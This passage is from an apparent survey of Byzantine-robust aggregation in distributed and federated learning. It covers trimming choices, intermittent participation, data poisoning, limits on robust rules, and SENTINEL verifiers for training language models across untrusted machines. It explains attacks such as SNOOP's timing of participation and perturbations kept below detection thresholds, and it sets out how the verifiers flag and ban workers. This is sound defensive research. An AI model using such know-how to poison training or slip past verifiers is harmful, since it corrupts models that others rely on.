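The table uses 100 workers with 5 corrupted. Its last column gives the trimmed mean's worst-case bias for one parameter with normal noise.

| Guess f̂ | Smallest possible κ | Distance allowed | Bias with normal noise |
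|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | unlimited | unlimited |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24σ | 0.11σ |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.34σ | 0.09σ |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.68σ | 0.07σ |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.95σ | 0.07σ |

When the noise is normally distributed, a high guess for the number of corrupted workers reduces the worst-case bias, because heavier trimming turns the rule into the median. A high guess does harm when honest messages are skewed, which is common when workers hold different data. Training error then rises in proportion to κ, so guessing 30 instead of 5 raises the error floor about eightfold.

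The median and the geometric median don't require an estimate of how many workers are corrupted. They always guard against the worst case, in which just under half are. Even with 100 honest workers and no attacker, the median's squared error can reach 0.96 times the honest variance.

### Workers who come and go

Even a server that knows the overall corrupted fraction can't be sure of the fraction in a given round. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, study systems such as satellite networks, where the set of available workers keeps changing. If k workers take part out of a large population with corrupted fraction δ, the chance that exactly i of them are corrupted is about

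(k choose i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ.

The table uses this formula to calculate the chance that at least half of the participants are corrupted, which defeats any robust rule. The columns for 500 rounds assume that rounds are independent.

| Workers per round | 10% corrupted, one round | 10% corrupted, 500 rounds | 20% corrupted, one round | 20% corrupted, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16% | 56% | 3.3% | almost certain |
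| 20 | 0.0007% | 0.4% | 0.26% | 73% |
| 50 | almost zero | almost zero | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

A rule tuned to tolerate fewer attackers fails sooner. With 10 workers per round and 10% corrupted overall, a server that trims two values at each end allows for two attackers, twice the average number. Three or more attackers are present in 7% of rounds, which exceeds that limit. Trimming more values protects those rounds but weakens the guarantee in all the others.

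Attackers can also choose when to take part. Suppose 10% of workers are corrupted and always available, while each honest worker is available a tenth of the time. The corrupted share of active workers is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53% on average. Maric and Abbas also cite an earlier attack, SNOOP, in which corrupted workers behave normally in busy rounds and attack when few workers are present.

They caution that a round over the limit doesn't necessarily damage the model, since that depends on what the corrupted workers send and how spread out the honest messages are. Their remedies include skipping rounds with too few workers and capping the influence of workers who appear suspiciously often. Skipping rounds slows training, and the cap requires a record of who took part, which memoryless rules don't keep.

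### Attackers who can only poison data

An attacker who controls a phone's data but not its software has less freedom, because the phone still computes an honest gradient from the bad examples, and some messages can't be produced that way. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope is always 0 or 1, so no training example can make an honest program produce a slope of 50. In their tests on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10, poisoned data had a negligible effect with up to 1% of workers corrupted, even with plain averaging and 1,000 times the usual amount of data on each corrupted worker.

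In the worst case, though, poisoned data can hurt training as much as arbitrary messages can. In the earlier example with three workers and a least-squares model, the corrupted worker needed only a bad data point to make the error unbounded. Boudou and colleagues explain that proofs about training loss depend on how well the server estimates the downhill direction, and both kinds of attacker can spoil that estimate to the same degree.

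They find a difference in the loss on new data. For a data distribution built for the purpose, with SMEA as the rule and at least a third of workers corrupted, arbitrary messages cause a larger gap between training loss and loss on new data than any data poisoning can. The ratio is at least of order

(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)),

which is 2 when a third of the workers are corrupted and about 3 with 7 of 15. In a small simulation with 15 workers, arbitrary messages did more harm at every number of corrupted workers from 1 to 7. Whether the difference below one third is only a constant factor remains open.

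Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a worker prove, without revealing its data, that it computed its message from data it had committed to beforehand. This would block the attack of Baruch and colleagues as designed, because the attacker computes its message from the mean and standard deviation of several workers' gradients. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule in case the committed data was itself bad.

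### The argument that robust rules prevent learning

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that the problem extends beyond any particular rule. Most rules accept or reject a message by its distance from a reference point. They prove that a participant who could perfectly separate good messages from bad ones this way would already know enough to solve the learning task alone, by generating candidate messages, keeping those that pass the test, and building a good model from them. A participant who needs the others must therefore accept some risk of manipulation.

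A larger clipping radius speeds up learning from honest workers, but it also lets attackers move the model faster. In an MNIST experiment with 18 honest and 2 corrupted workers, each worker used a form of centred clipping that clips the others' messages around its own. With a radius of 0.5, the model learned nothing in 50 epochs even without an attack. With a radius of 5, it learned quickly, but under attack the corrupted workers gained almost complete control within 50 epochs.

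Some rules instead test whether a message improves the model on sample data, as the validator in the Covenant run did. These rules face a similar trade-off, because a participant with little data judges messages poorly. In an MNIST test with ten honest participants, one that held 10% of the data accepted about a third of the messages that would have made the model worse.

Two further experiments copied published applications, and their results are harder to interpret. With 2 of 10 workers corrupted, a diabetes model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, with an error rate of 32%. The best error rate in the original study was also 32%, so the failure is not visible from the error rate alone. With one of 11 vehicles corrupted, a steering model had more than twice the error of the published version, but Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 epochs instead of 3,000.

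Work from before 2024 already answers part of Raynal and Troncoso's argument. Their theorem concerns perfect separation, but Krum and the trimmed mean only try to limit the error. The convergence results for worker momentum show that the attackers' influence can shrink towards zero while the model keeps learning, provided all workers draw from the same distribution. Their argument is stronger when the distributions differ, because the error then can't be reduced below order δG².

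Their proof also does not account for computation time. A participant who can recognise good messages could find them by searching, but the search may be too slow to be practical. Many distributed training runs use workers for their computing power rather than their private data, and in those runs a server can gain a great deal from workers even if it knows how to check their messages. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some risk may be tolerable in applications such as advertising, though not in medicine or driving.

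### Language models on untrusted machines

The reassuring results for phones assume that the operator can stop one attacker from running thousands of fake participants. A training run open to strangers does not have a billion honest phones to dilute an attacker's influence, and adding machines is cheap by comparison. The Agora run reduced this risk by verifying each machine's software.

Large models raise a further problem. A consumer graphics card often can't hold the whole model, so each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Those messages feed directly into other machines' work, so the server has no chance to replace their mean with a median. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifier machines between the stages instead. Each verifier does the following:

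1. It keeps a running average of the results and gradients that pass through its stage, starting with a warm-up period in which every worker is honest.
2. It measures how far each new message lies from that average in four ways, including the share of entries whose sign has flipped.
3. It flags messages whose distance is unusual compared with past honest distances, and adjusts the threshold to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.
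4. It bans a worker after five violations, or at once if a message is 100 times over the threshold. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 workers. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the verifiers caught the most harmful attacks most reliably and sometimes missed weaker ones. They conclude from their analysis that undetected workers have a negligible effect on convergence.

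One of their attacks is based on the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but it leaves out the consistent direction that made the original dangerous. Instead, it multiplies each entry's standard deviation by a random number. In tests by Fang and colleagues, random errors did almost no harm, even without a trusted verifier. A small push that stays below the threshold and keeps its direction for thousands of steps would be a much harder test.

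Malinovsky and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the server's aggregation rule in their work on Muon, but their language model had 38 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest SENTINEL model.
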